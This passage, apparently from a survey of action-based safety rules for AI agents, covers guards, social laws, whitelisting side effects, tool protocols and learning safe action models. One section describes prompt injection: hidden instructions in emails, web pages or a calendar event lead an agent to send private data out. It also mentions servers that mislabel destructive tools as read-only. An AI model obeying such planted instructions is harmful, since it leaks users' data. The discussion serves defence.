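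The proof of this difficulty starts from a standard puzzle, which is to choose "true" or "false" for each of many variables so that every clause in a list, such as "x, or y, or not z", is satisfied. It turns the puzzle into an agent that has to move along a chain of states, with one step for each clause. At the step for this example clause, the agent can use the action "x", "y" or "not z". The action "x" moves it forward only if the law prohibits the action "not x", and the same goes for the others. The agent can therefore reach the end only if the law makes a consistent choice for every variable that satisfies every clause, so a fast method of finding useful laws could also be used to solve the puzzle.

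The effects of this agent's actions depend on the law in force, like those of turning left at a junction. This makes the problem harder than calculating guards for the cart. The cart's actions have the same effects whichever of them the designer forbids, so a program can remove bad states one after another. A new prohibition in a social law can change the effects of other actions, so a program may have to reconsider actions it has already allowed or forbidden.

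Shoham and Tennenholtz found that the problem becomes manageable if the number of transitions from each state is limited and three other conditions hold: there is a fixed number of focal states, each agent can get from any one to any other by a short plan, and that plan always passes through the same sequence of states. If any of those three is missing, the problem is NP-complete even with the limit on transitions.

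A more natural condition is that the agent is modular. Its state consists of separate components, such as a robot's location, the direction it faces and the position of its arm. Each component has only a few possible values, and only a few laws affect how it changes. For example, some traffic laws may affect how a robot moves along a corridor, but a law against taking the last cookie without telling anybody does not. For modular agents, the time needed to find a useful law grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states (polynomial time).

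This result is of limited practical help because the number of states is enormous. For the office assistant with 30 yes/no properties, a method whose running time grew with the square of the number of states would need about 10¹⁸ steps, which would take more than 36 years at a billion steps per second. The theorem still gives a reason to prefer rules that interact with few other rules.

These results shouldn't discourage designers entirely. They concern the worst case, and a designer needs to find a law only once if the agents and their environment stay the same. People also find good laws without exhaustive search. Shoham and Tennenholtz point out that we can see the value of keeping to the right without simulating everyone's journeys.

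Writing a law by hand can be harder than it looks. Shoham and Tennenholtz wanted a better traffic law than the one that sends every robot around the whole grid. Giving way to robots from the right soon led to deadlocks. Their solution has eight clauses, which include one-way streets, priority at junctions for whichever robot arrives first, and a prescribed route through each block. Under it, a journey that would take n steps on an empty n-by-n grid takes at most about three times as long, if there are few robots for the size of the grid. They admit that the law "might seem strange at first", and their results depend on its strangest clause.

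### Richer conditions for social laws

Social laws are already action-based specifications, so putting rules in that form doesn't make them easy to find. But more expressive conditions don't necessarily make them harder to find. In *Synthesizing Social Laws with ATL Conditions*, Galimullin and Kuijer (2024) use alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) to let the condition on an action refer to what groups of agents could bring about later. A company could use ATL to write "the agent may delete a file only if the backup team would still be able to restore it, whatever anybody else did".

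Finding a law of this kind that achieves a given goal is still NP-complete. The main step in the proof is to show that if a suitable law exists, there is one short enough for a computer to check quickly. Galimullin and Kuijer expect the problem to become far harder if conditions can also refer to the past, or if one law has to work in every possible model rather than in one given model. The second case is closer to what people usually want from a general safety rule.

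One formal approach requires every law to leave each agent at least one action in every state, an assumption that would be dangerous in a safety specification. If a law forbids everything an agent could do in some state, the law does not apply to that agent there, and the agent may do anything. The same happens if a designer combines two laws that conflict. If one law permits a robot only to wait and another permits it only to reverse, then under both laws together it may also drive forward. This conveniently keeps the logic free of dead ends, but it removes all restrictions in a situation where every option has a known objection.

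### Listing the changes an agent may make

Nobody can list everything an agent might damage. *Worrying about the Vase* (TurnTrout, 2018) therefore suggests that the designer list the few changes the agent may make and discourage all others, an approach it calls "whitelisting". The title refers to a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room, and so knocks over a vase in its way.

TurnTrout's agent divides the world into objects and estimates the probability that each one is a vase, a chair, a pile of shards and so on. If the robot's path takes it through a vase, an object that was almost certainly a vase becomes almost certainly a pile of shards. The agent receives a penalty proportional to the probability that has moved from "vase" to "shards", unless that change is on the whitelist. Each entry on the whitelist permits a change in one direction only, so the list can allow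 mending vases without allowing breaking them. The designer can compile it from videos of acceptable changes.

TurnTrout's proposal specifies safe behaviour by the changes an agent makes, rather than by states or actions. A rule about the change from vase to shards covers pushing the vase, dropping it and driving a cart into the table it stands on, so the designer needn't think of all the ways to break one. Weld and Etzioni's agent also judged its actions by what they changed, but it could change anything that nobody had told it to protect. TurnTrout's agent is penalised for any change not listed as acceptable, so if the designer forgets to list a harmless one, the agent only misses an opportunity. A large enough reward can still outweigh the penalty.

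TurnTrout tested the idea in 100 randomly generated grid worlds in which the agent had to reach a goal quickly. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. With a whitelist and a reasonable amount of noise in its observations, the agent completed every level without side effects. This is a good result for such a simple method, but the simulation supplied the objects and their classes, so the hard part of the vocabulary problem was already solved.

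Outside such a simulation, the classes matter a great deal. TurnTrout admits that the agent would receive no penalty for wiping a hard drive with a powerful magnet, because a blank hard drive is still a hard drive. The agent might also revise its classes. If it came to regard a tiled floor as a collection of separate tiles, pulling them up would no longer count as destroying a floor. A rival method lists which features of the world an agent may change, and TurnTrout asks whether a door that is slightly ajar would count as open. Object classes raise the same kind of question, such as whether a chipped vase is still a vase.

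One reader asked how the whitelist would generalise. To let an agent repaint tiles in any of ten colours, the designer would need to permit 90 separate changes, and the videos won't show them all. If the agent learns from a few examples that tiles may change from any colour to any other, it might draw the same conclusion about traffic lights. TurnTrout accepted that the agent might incur some penalty for painting tiles.

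Permitted changes can also combine. TurnTrout notes that if the list permits changes from a to b and from b to c, it in effect permits the change from a to c. A company that lets its agent turn old contracts into archived files, and archived files into free disk space, has therefore let the agent destroy old contracts.

The most serious objection is clinginess, TurnTrout's term for an agent's incentive to stop people from changing things. The agent receives a penalty whenever an object changes in an unlisted way, whoever is responsible, so it might even lock objects away where nobody could touch them. Another reader considered this the worst flaw, since a safeguard should not make a well-behaved AI behave badly. Guards don't have this problem because they restrict only the agent's own actions.

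The same reader saw no good time to apply the penalty. If only immediate changes count, the agent incurs no penalty when the vases fall over after it has finished. If later changes also count, the agent might cure a patient and then kill him, because a living patient would go on to cause unlisted changes.

A third suggestion was to penalise only changes that would not have happened if the agent had done nothing. TurnTrout thought this would help but not enough. The penalty would still cover people's responses to what the agent does, so the agent would still have a reason to restrict people.

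Another commenter doubted that avoiding side effects could help with tasks such as "make money" or "win this war", which can't succeed without many side effects. An AI would need a detailed understanding of its user's values to choose the acceptable ones, and then it wouldn't need a separate whitelist. TurnTrout replied that the whitelist is an extra precaution for designers who aren't sure they have given the AI the right goals. That precaution is sensible for carrying a box across a room, but to use it for running a business, the designer would have to decide in advance which changes to customers, suppliers and competitors are acceptable, and she would need the general rules she had hoped to avoid writing.

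## Agents that gain new actions

Designers often have to write safety rules for an agent whose list of actions will grow later. Mandel and colleagues recommended action-based specification for this kind of agent, having studied an educational game in which experts could keep adding hints. If every action has its own rule, adding an action requires writing roughly one new rule, but ensuring that the agent is still safe can take much more work.

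### Where new actions come from

An agent can learn new actions for itself. Researchers in reinforcement learning call a learned skill, such as "drive to the charger", an option. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) define an option as a set of states in which it may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a rule for when to stop. The set of starting states has the same form as a guard, but it normally specifies the states in which the skill is available, and the skill may be unsafe in some of them.

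An option also runs for many steps, so a check at the start can be out of date before the end. Suppose the file agent learns the skill "tidy this folder", which deletes old files one after another. If the agent checks only at the start that nobody is using the folder, a colleague could open a file halfway through and the agent could then delete it. Making each deletion pass the deletion guard prevents this. If existing actions keep their guards in this way, a skill made up entirely of them needs no guard of its own to obey single-step rules, because in each state the agent can still take only the actions it could take before.

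Other new actions come from outside the agent. Chandak, Theocharous and colleagues (2019), in *Lifelong Learning with a Changing Action Set*, mention engineers who add parts to a robot, new medicines that a prescribing system can recommend, and new products in a shop. They extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. The agent starts with no actions, and from time to time a batch of new ones is added to those it already has. Everything else, including the effects of the old actions, stays the same.

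Chandak and colleagues want the agent to go on earning reward without learning everything again. They assume that each action corresponds to a point in a hidden space, and that actions close together have similar effects. If e₁ and e₂ are the points for two actions, then for some fixed number ρ:

‖P(s′ | s, e₁) − P(s′ | s, e₂)‖₁ ≤ ρ‖e₁ − e₂‖₁

The left side adds up the differences between the two actions' probabilities of leading to each possible next state. The agent learns to pick a point in the space, and a separate part of the program turns that point into an available action. Only that part has to change when new actions arrive. If new actions keep arriving from all over the space, the best policy with the available actions approaches the best policy with all possible actions.

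The similarity assumption is too weak to justify giving a new action the guard of the most similar old one. Even if the differences between the two actions' outcome probabilities add up to only 0.02, the new action could cause a disaster 1% of the time in a state where the old one never does. This might hardly affect the average reward, but it could seriously injure someone in front of the cart. Chandak and colleagues also point out that if new actions bore no relation to old ones, there would be very little hope of using past experience.

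Agents built on language models can gain actions in the form of software tools, often through the Model Context Protocol. In this common standard, a program called a server offers tools to a client, the program that runs the agent. Developers download the protocol's main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to its July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), lets a server change its list of tools. The list can also depend on the caller's authorisation, so an agent may gain actions when somebody widens its permissions, even if nobody has written a new tool. According to the change log of the Model Context Protocol (2026), the list no longer varies from one connection to another. This makes reviewing easier, because a designer can look at one list for each set of permissions.

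The client may not have the latest list, though. Servers notify only clients that have asked to be told about changes, and clients can keep a copy of the list for a period that the server suggests (five minutes in the specification's example). A slightly old list does no harm if the server has only added a tool, since the agent doesn't know about the new tool yet. An old list is more dangerous if the server has changed what an existing tool does, because a guard attached to the tool's name would then apply to behaviour that the guard's author never considered.

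Tools from different servers can also share a name, such as "search", and the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients add a server identifier to tell them apart. A designer should therefore attach each guard to a particular tool from a particular server.

### The argument for guards

The case for using action-based specification with such agents has four premises:

1. When an agent gains an action, the designer has to write only one new guard.
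2. The guards on the old actions remain correct.
3. Whoever supplies the new action knows when it is safe, and can write its guard.
4. Until somebody writes a guard, the agent may not use the new action.

If all four are true, an agent can go on gaining actions safely at a cost of one guard each.

### One new action and one new property

Suppose the file agent gains the action "compress", which replaces a file with a smaller version and is safe whenever nobody is using the file. A designer using guards adds a fourth line, "compress: nobody is using the file". A designer using a table of eight states has to consider all eight and add "compress" to the four rows in which the file is not in use.

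Both designers judged the same eight new state-action pairs. The first did less work because one condition was enough to judge all eight. Conditions also help a designer who works by state. If she has written the file agent's rules as three prohibitions, each based on a fact about the file, she needs to reread them and extend the one about files in use to cover compression.

The advantage reverses if the company introduces legal holds that forbid both deletion and compression, which double the number of states to 16. The designer who uses guards has to review all four guards and add "not under legal hold" to two of them. The designer who writes rules by state only has to add one rule, "if the file is under legal hold, do not delete or compress it".

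| Change | Guards | Rules by state | Full table of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| New action "compress" | write 1 | review 3, change 1 | review 8 rows, change 4 |
| New property "under legal hold" | review 4, change 2 | write 1 | write 8 new rows |

Guards are convenient when the agent gains an action, and rules by state are convenient when the world gains a property. The full table takes the most work in both cases.

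If nobody reviews the four guards after the company introduces legal holds, they permit 18 state-action pairs in the eight new states, six of which are unsafe (two deletions and four compressions). The full table, by contrast, has no rows for these states, so a program that looks for an exact match blocks every action on a file under legal hold until somebody adds the rows. A program that ignores the new column would permit the same six unsafe pairs as the guards.

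An agent connected to several servers could gain ten tools in an afternoon, while a company might introduce a new property, such as a legal hold, once in several years. This difference favours guards. But new actions can also bring new properties. Before the agent could compress files, nobody needed to record whether a file was compressed. Afterwards it may matter, because a customer might not have software that can open a compressed file, and the designer has to re-examine the guard on sending.

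### An emergency stop for the cart

The claim that old guards remain correct is mostly true for a single agent with an accurate transition model. Suppose an engineer gives the cart an emergency stop that immediately reduces its speed to 0 without moving it. Before this, at speed 3, the cart had to be at least 3 units from the wall to brake, 6 to keep its speed and 10 to accelerate.

With the emergency stop, the cart can save itself from any state with d ≥ 0. No such state is a dead end any more, so the procedure that repeatedly removes states has nothing to remove, and K\*, the set of states from which the cart can stay safe for ever, now contains every state with d ≥ 0. A guard only has to make sure that the next move doesn't take the cart past the wall:

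- Brake: d ≥ v − 1, or 2 at speed 3.
- Keep speed: d ≥ v, or 3 at speed 3.
- Accelerate: d ≥ v + 1, or 4 at speed 3.

The cart crashed under these one-step rules when it had only its brakes. The old guards of 3, 6 and 10 still permit nothing unsafe, but they are now too strict. At distance 5 and speed 3, for example, they force the cart to brake even though it could safely accelerate.

In general, giving an agent a new action can enlarge K\* but not shrink it, because every state in the old K\* still has an old action that is certain to keep the agent inside the old K\*. The designer can therefore keep the old guards unchanged, as long as the guard on the new action also keeps the agent inside the old K\*. The emergency stop meets this condition because a stationary cart can always stay where it is.

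Relaxing the old guards can leave the cart dependent on the emergency stop. The relaxed guards allow a cart at distance 4 and speed 3 to accelerate, which takes it to the wall at speed 4. It then crashes unless the emergency stop works. Under the old guards, the brakes alone would have been enough. A cautious designer might add the stop but keep the old guards, so that the cart has two independent ways to avoid the wall.

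Losing an action is therefore more dangerous than gaining one. If the engineer relaxes all three guards and later removes the emergency stop, all three become unsound, even though nobody has edited them since.

### When a new action makes an old permission dangerous

The result for the cart depends on the new action having a good guard, because a carelessly written guard can make previously safe actions dangerous.

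Suppose the file agent gains the action "purge backup", which frees space on the backup system. The action's author writes the guard "the backup is more than a year old". The agent deletes an old file that has a backup and nobody is using. Later it purges the backup, which is more than a year old. Both actions passed their guards, but no copy of the file is left.

The deletion guard was adequate only because the agent had no way to remove backups. The simplest fix is to make the new guard also require that the original file still exists. A guard derived from the state constraint "at least one copy of every file must exist" would have included this condition, but someone writing the guard by hand and thinking only about backups could easily leave it out.

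The problem is worse when a different agent gains the new action. For example, the storage team's agent might start purging old backups. The file agent can't decline to use this action, because another agent makes that choice. For the file agent, the transition model has changed, because the last copy may now disappear at any time after a deletion. The deletion guard is now unsound, even though the file agent has gained no new actions and its designer may not have heard about the change.

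The same difficulty affects agents that combine tools from several suppliers. In a March post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog, the maintainers point out that the risk of a tool for searching emails depends on the agent's other tools. They cite what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or an email, and a language model can't reliably tell them apart from its user's instructions. If the agent has all three capabilities, the attacker can get it to read private data and send it out.

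Researchers have demonstrated such an attack using a calendar server, a tool that runs code on the user's computer, and a calendar event whose description contained malicious instructions. The protocol's maintainers think the code-running tool would be dangerous however the agent got it, but that the protocol adds to the risk by making it easy for users to assemble a dangerous combination. The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but not how often agents with imported tools cause harm.

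Guards written one tool at a time are poorly suited to this problem. When an agent with 20 tools gains another, it has 20 new pairs of tools and 190 new groups of three. Nobody will review all of these combinations each time a tool is added.

A reader of Willison's newsletter suggested labelling each tool by whether it reads private data, handles untrusted content or can send data out. Once an agent had processed untrusted content, a single rule would block every tool that can send data out, unless a person approved. A new tool would then need correct labels instead of a review of every combination of tools. The rule depends on the agent's history and covers kinds of action, so it goes beyond a separate guard for each tool.

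### Which changes preserve earlier checks

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) examines whether a proof that an agent obeys its rules still holds after the agent modifies its own plan. A plan is an automaton that specifies which actions are allowed in each state and the conditions for moving from one state to another. Before the agent starts work, a program checks the plan by searching everything the agent could do under it.

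Gordon's example is a lander on another planet with two rovers. The far rover collects samples and hands them to an intermediate rover, which takes them to the lander. The designer might want to verify that the intermediate rover never makes a delivery while the lander is transmitting to Earth, and that whenever the far rover hands over samples, the lander eventually receives something.

Removing an allowed action, or narrowing the condition for moving between two states, preserves every property the check established. Such a change can only remove possible action sequences, and those properties held for all of the original sequences. For example, if the lander's transmitter breaks, the lander can drop "transmit" from its plan without a new check.

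Adding an action or loosening a condition creates sequences that the earlier check didn't cover, so the property may fail. Gordon describes an agent that discovers a new action, d, and allows itself to take it in one of its states. The agent could never take d under its old plan, so a proof about that plan doesn't cover what happens when it does.

If moving a condition from one transition to another doesn't let the agent reach any new state or action, properties of the form "the agent never does X" still hold, but properties of the form "after X, the agent eventually does Y" may fail. In one of Gordon's examples, action a always leads to action d. After a change, a can also leave the agent in the same state, so the agent can repeat a for ever and never reach d.

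This matters for the file agent because even a harmless new action can break a guarantee about the future. If the company relies on the agent eventually backing up every file it creates, an agent that gains "compress" could spend all its time compressing files and never back them up, even if the guard on compression is correct.

A designer can express a new permission with one new guard, but may still have to recheck the whole plan. Gordon's methods reduce this work by rechecking only what a change could have affected. In the best case, one of them was about half a billion times faster than a standard check from scratch.

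The result that removing actions is always safe does not contradict what happened when the cart lost its emergency stop, because Gordon's properties apply to endless sequences of actions. Suppose the cart has only its original actions and loses its brakes while it is 3 units from the wall at speed 3. Its guards forbid every other action, so the plan has no endless sequence through this state and therefore no violation, even though a real cart would keep moving and hit the wall.

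Gordon requires the agent to check that a change has left it with at least one possible sequence. The cart's plan would pass this check because it still includes the sequence in which the cart never sets off. If a machine keeps moving without being told to, its designer should also check that every state the machine can reach still has a permitted action.

### Laws with as few restrictions as possible

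Agents that share a social law face the same question when one of them changes. In *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000) propose choosing a law with as few restrictions as possible. They call a law useful if it guarantees safety and still lets each agent reach its goals. A useful law is minimal if no other useful law forbids only part of what it forbids. Their earlier paper, *Minimal Social Laws* (1998), explains that a minimal law gives an agent whose abilities or aims change the most freedom to find a new way of behaving without getting in the others' way.

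They illustrate the idea with robots on a ring of stations. At each step, a robot can move one station clockwise or anticlockwise, or stay where it is. A law that makes every robot always move clockwise prevents collisions and gets every robot to every station, but it leaves them no choice. If a robot could no longer move clockwise, it would have no legal action left, whereas a less restrictive law might leave it one.

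A law with few restrictions helps much less with the safety of new abilities. If one robot learns to jump two stations clockwise, the law "move one station clockwise" forbids the jump. The law "do not stay where you are and do not move anticlockwise" allows it, and robots can then collide. For example, a robot at station 1 could jump to station 3 just as the robot at station 2 moves there. The two versions treat the three original moves identically and differ only on actions that did not exist when the law was written.

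Fitoussi and Tennenholtz think that systems with smaller social laws are likely to cope better with changes in the agents' abilities, but accept that some changes will require a new law. The cart's guards could be relaxed with a simple formula, but Fitoussi and Tennenholtz prove that relaxing a given social law by removing constraints is NP-hard in general. They also describe a restricted setting with an efficient way to construct a minimal law.

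### Who can write the new guard

The supplier of a new action usually knows things about it that the agent's designer doesn't. Whoever wrote the compression tool knows, for instance, whether it damages a file that somebody is editing. But they don't know which of the company's files are under legal hold, or that a customer can't open compressed files, so their guard can cover only the conditions that depend on the tool itself.

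A tool's description may also be wrong, by mistake or on purpose. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can attach four yes/no hints to each tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it reaches outside a closed environment. These hints stay the same whatever the state, so they aren't guards. The Model Context Protocol group that works on them hasn't yet decided whether to add hints that can change between calls.

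A server can label a tool as read-only and then use it to delete the user's files, as the maintainers note on the Model Context Protocol blog. The specification therefore requires clients to treat such hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. When the hints were first discussed, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use information it couldn't trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore hints from untrusted servers.

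This goes a little too far, because a client can safely act on a warning from an untrusted server. If the server wrongly describes its tool as destructive, the worst likely result is that the client asks the user an unnecessary question. If the client relies on a false claim that a tool only reads, the user may lose files. A company can apply the same idea to guards by requiring both the supplier's condition and its own to be true, so that the supplier can add restrictions but can't remove any.

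Suppliers can also build conditions into their tools. Since the Model Context Protocol release of July 2026, a tool can respond to a call with a request for more information, and the client then repeats the call with that information included. In the release announcement, the database company Supabase welcomed this change because its tools can now request confirmation before they run a query that would delete data. Supabase's server can inspect the database at that moment, which the agent's designer can't do in advance. Such a check protects users from honest mistakes but not from a dishonest supplier.

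### Describing effects instead

A state constraint covers a new action without a new rule, as long as somebody adds the action's effects to the transition model. The engineer who fitted the emergency stop needed to know only that it sets the speed to 0 without moving the cart, and the stop's guard then followed from the constraint d ≥ 0. If the company has written "at least one copy of every file must exist", a program can work out when purging a backup is safe. The supplier needs to know only what the purge tool does, and can know nothing about the company.

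This is a better division of labour than asking suppliers for guards, but it still depends on their honesty. It also needs more detail than the protocol's hints provide. The "destructive" hint doesn't specify what the tool destroys, so a program couldn't use it to distinguish purging a backup from deleting the original.

If the company can't rely on a tool's description, it can restrict what any tool can do. For guarantees, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (a closed environment for running software) rather than hints. A tool in a sandbox without a network connection can't send files to anyone, however new it is and whatever its supplier claims. The restriction also blocks harmless uses of the network, such as checking for updates.

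Such a sandbox acts as a guard on a more basic action, opening a network connection, which every tool must take to send anything out. It therefore covers new tools automatically, for the same reason that a learned skill made up of guarded deletions needs no guard of its own. But it can't use facts that are available only at the higher level. A network control might detect that a program is sending data to an outside address, but not whether the data come from a confidential file.

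### Forbidden until somebody writes a guard

Whether a new action is forbidden by default depends on whether the designer writes permissions or prohibitions. Requiring a guard for every action has the attractive effect of forbidding a new action until it has one, but a table that lists safe actions by state also excludes any action that nobody has entered. The rule "if somebody is using the file, do not delete it" does not stop an agent from compressing the file, and neither do the constraints in a social law, because they are attached to actions.

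Under the Model Context Protocol, clients should assume that a tool without hints can make changes, including destructive ones, is unsafe to repeat and reaches the outside world. According to the maintainers' post on the protocol's blog, many servers provide no hints, and clients differ in how strictly they apply these assumptions. Developers of autonomous agents tend to see requests for confirmation as a nuisance and rely on sandboxes instead. GitHub offers a blunter control, a read-only mode for its tools, and about 17% of users turn it on.

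Forbidding new actions also has a drawback when a new action uses a safety device. The cart is not allowed to use the emergency stop until somebody writes a guard for it. This is tolerable if the cart keeps its old guards, which never rely on the stop, but it would be a serious mistake if the designer had already relaxed them.

The default also protects only against abilities that are added as new actions. If an agent can already run any command, it can write a script for purging backups, and the default doesn't forbid this because the agent has gained no new action.

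## Learning from experience when an action is safe

The argument for attaching a guard to each new action depends on somebody being able to write the guard, and sometimes nobody can. Suppose the supplier of the compression tool has gone out of business, and the manual doesn't explain when the tool works. But staff have compressed files by hand for years, and the shared drive keeps a log of every time it worked. A program could learn a guard from that log without trying the tool.

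*Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models* (Juba, Le and Stern, 2021) describes a method for learning when an action is safe and proves that it works under certain assumptions. The method, safe action model (SAM) learning, is meant for agents for which even one failed action is unacceptable, so they can't learn by trial and error. It uses only records of earlier successful runs by people or other agents. The records give each action and the states before and after it.

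### Dropping one condition at a time

SAM learning starts with the strictest possible guard for each action, which requires every condition the guard could contain. The file agent's three yes/no facts give six conditions, because a guard could require each fact to be true or to be false. No file can be both in use and not in use, so at first the guard forbids compression in every state.

The program then reads the log. If compression succeeded in a state where some condition was false, that condition can't be necessary, so the program drops it. Suppose that compression really works whenever nobody is using the file, which is true in four of the eight states. The program doesn't know this, but three log entries are enough to find it:

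| Successful compression of a file that is | Conditions dropped | Guard afterwards | States allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing logged yet) | none | all six conditions | 0 |
| backed up, not in use, not confidential | no backup, in use, confidential | backed up, not in use and not confidential | 1 |
| not backed up, not in use, not confidential | backed up | not in use and not confidential | 2 |
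| backed up, not in use, confidential | not confidential | not in use | 4 |

After two successes, the guard allows only two of the four states where compression works. The third success gives the true guard, which also allows compressing a confidential file that has no backup and is not in use, although the log contains no such case. The program will never drop the condition "not in use", because compression never succeeds on a file that somebody is using.

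The program learns effects in the opposite direction. It starts by assuming that the action changes nothing, then adds an effect whenever a fact becomes true during the action.

Juba and colleagues call a learned model safe if every action it allows in a state works there and leads to the state the model predicts. They prove that their method always produces a safe model. The program never drops a necessary condition, because such a condition was true in every recorded success. The learned guard therefore contains all the necessary conditions, and perhaps some unnecessary ones. The program can miss an effect only if the fact that the action makes true was already true before every recorded success. In that case the guard includes that fact as a condition, so it is true before the action and stays true afterwards, as the model predicts.

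A model can fit the log perfectly and still be unsafe. The guard "compress anything" fits every recorded success. A guard that allowed compression only on files in use or with a backup would also fit, if every file compressed successfully in the log met that condition. SAM learning picks the strictest guard that fits. Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model that fits the same log can allow more, because any condition the log hasn't ruled out might be a real precondition.

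### How many successes it takes

The guard may still be too strict, so the useful question is how often it will block something that would have worked. Suppose that past and future tasks come from the same source. Juba and colleagues show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned model will fail to solve at most a share ε of future solvable tasks if the number of recorded runs m satisfies

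m ≥ (L ln 3 + ln(1/δ)) / ε

Here L is twice the number of ways to pair a fact with an action it could apply to, since each fact could matter both to the guard and to the effects. In each of these L places, the fact must be true, must be false, or doesn't appear, so there are at most 3^L models. A model that fails on more than a share ε of tasks remains after m runs only if none of them exposes its fault. The probability of this is at most (1 − ε)^m, which is no more than e^(−εm). Multiplying by 3^L bounds the probability that any such model remains, and requiring this bound to be at most δ gives the formula.

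For compression alone, with three facts, L is 6, so 192 runs are enough to set both ε and δ to 5%. An office assistant with 50 actions and 30 facts about each file would need about 66,000 runs. That is a lot of logged work, but far less than judging 54 billion state-action pairs. The number of files doesn't affect the bound, because a success on one file is evidence about all of them.

In practice, SAM learning can need far fewer runs than the formula requires. The formula gives 324 runs for Juba and colleagues' example of a truck that moves, loads and unloads packages. But in tests on twelve standard planning problems, SAM learning recovered the exact model from one or two runs, each containing many actions. FAMA, a rival program that looks for any model that fits the data, needed at least as many recorded actions and often more (52 instead of 16 in one case).

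The bound concerns typical tasks, so the guard is most likely to be too strict in rare situations. If only one compressed file in a thousand is confidential, hundreds of successes will usually occur before the program drops the condition "not confidential". Until then it refuses to compress confidential files, but these are so rare that the refusals hardly affect the failure rate.

### When the log or the assumptions are wrong

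The proof assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, that the log records every relevant fact correctly, and that a guard is a list of conditions joined by "and". The last assumption fails for a guard on deletion that requires a file either to have an up-to-date backup or to be easy to recreate. Suppose the log contains the deletions of a backed-up report that couldn't be recreated and a preview image that had no backup. The program drops "easy to recreate" because of the report and "backed up" because of the image. The resulting guard allows the agent to delete a file that is neither backed up nor easy to recreate.

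Juba and colleagues point out that the program can remedy this by treating each either-or combination as one more condition to keep or drop. "Backed up or easy to recreate" was true in both successes, so it stays. This lengthens the list of conditions. With 30 facts, there are 60 single conditions and another 1,740 combinations of two, so the program needs more data to eliminate the unnecessary ones.

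Errors in the log are also dangerous, because the program never restores a condition it has dropped. If the log wrongly lists one file as in use when compression succeeded, the learned guard loses its only real condition. Juba and colleagues believe the method could tolerate random errors if every fact is equally likely to be wrong, or if the error rate for each fact is known. Even then, the model would be safe only with high probability. They think learning a safe model is impossible if the error rates are unknown and differ between facts, and the environment is also partly random.

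### A predictable result can be harmful

Under this definition, a safe model guarantees that a plan will run as predicted, but not that it will be harmless. If the log contains a case where someone sent a confidential file to a stranger and it arrived, SAM learning drops "not confidential" from the preconditions for sending.

Mordoch, Scala and colleagues explain in *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) that they call this property safety partly because it lets a planner enforce more conventional kinds of safety. SAM learning can supply the transition model for a derived guard, but a person still has to supply the state constraint.

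The two meanings are easy to confuse, as Mordoch and colleagues' own example shows. They describe a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type, and say that a safe model would never permit giving it to such a patient. Under their definition, however, a safe model can permit this as long as it predicts the reaction.

To learn directly which actions are harmless, the program would need different labels. A reviewer would have to decide whether each logged action did harm, and the program would drop a condition only if it was false in a case the reviewer had cleared. Judging harm is harder than recording whether a command worked, because the harm may appear months later or result from several actions together. A single mistaken clearance could also permanently remove a condition that protects people.

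### Effects that depend on circumstances

In basic SAM learning, an action has the same effects wherever it is allowed. Mordoch and colleagues extend the method to conditional effects, such as the allergic reaction. Their program, Conditional-SAM, keeps a list of possible causes for each effect and crosses out those inconsistent with the log.

Suppose the only patient who had a reaction was over 60 and had the rare blood type, and it's impossible to tell from the log which of these was responsible. Conditional-SAM forbids the medicine for patients with exactly one of the two traits, because it can't predict whether they will react. It allows the medicine for patients with neither, who won't react, and for patients with both, who certainly will. A designer who wanted to prevent reactions would have to forbid reactions separately.

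The designer must also set n, the maximum number of facts that can jointly trigger an effect. The amount of data needed grows exponentially with n, and Mordoch and colleagues prove that this holds for every method with the same safety guarantee. If the log has no example of an action being taken when three particular facts are true, the action might have an unwanted effect in that situation, so a method that guarantees safety has to forbid it there. With 30 facts, there are 32,480 ways to choose three facts and set each to true or false.

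In tests, planning programs using the learned models solved every new task in three of the six planning problems, 25% in a fourth, 16% in a fifth and none in the sixth, where some effects depended on three facts. In the fourth and fifth, the learned guards were almost exactly as permissive as the real ones, but the programs ran out of time or memory, probably because the learned guards were so complicated.

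### Guards with numbers

Guards on machines usually involve quantities such as distance and speed. *Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (Mordoch, Shperberg and colleagues, 2023) presents a version called N-SAM, which treats each success as a point on a graph. Its guard is the convex hull of these points, the region inside a rubber band stretched around them. The guard is safe if the states where the action works form a convex region, one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

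Suppose the cart has kept its speed on three occasions and still stopped before the wall: at distance 1 and speed 1, at distance 20 and speed 1, and at distance 6 and speed 3. The true guard is d ≥ v(v + 1)/2, which describes a convex region. The three points form a triangle that covers distances from 3.5 to 13 at speed 2, so the learned guard lets the cart keep that speed from 4 to 13 units away. It forbids this at 3 units, which would be safe, and at 14 units or more, where the wall is even further away. A person would see that extra distance can't make keeping speed unsafe, but the three points don't imply it.

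N-SAM needs at least one more suitable observation than there are quantities, so the cart's two quantities require three points that don't lie on a line. With fewer, it forbids the action altogether. An improved version, N-SAM\*, allows an action in at least some states even if the log contains it only once. Mordoch and colleagues prove that no safe method can make better use of the data.

Some guards are impossible to learn in this way, however much data there is. One such family is single linear inequalities between two quantities, such as "speed must not exceed distance". Any point outside the hull can be separated from all the recorded successes by a straight line, which might be the true boundary. If successes lie on a circle, each new one falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, so the learned guard keeps blocking actions that would work. Another family is either-or limits, such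 as "below 3 or above 7", where the forbidden gap could lie between any two recorded values. A very strict method can still be safe in these cases, but it can't also be guaranteed to allow most of the actions that would work. Mordoch and colleagues note that separate upper and lower limits on each quantity are learnable.

### Learning safety rules from labelled sessions

SAM learning doesn't use judgements about harm, and its guarantees depend on a clean log. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from human judgements but offers no such guarantees. It revises safety rules for agents built on language models. An expert writes the first version in a rule language called AgentSpec, and people label recorded sessions as safe or unsafe. The system counts a session as unsafe if any rule fires on any step.

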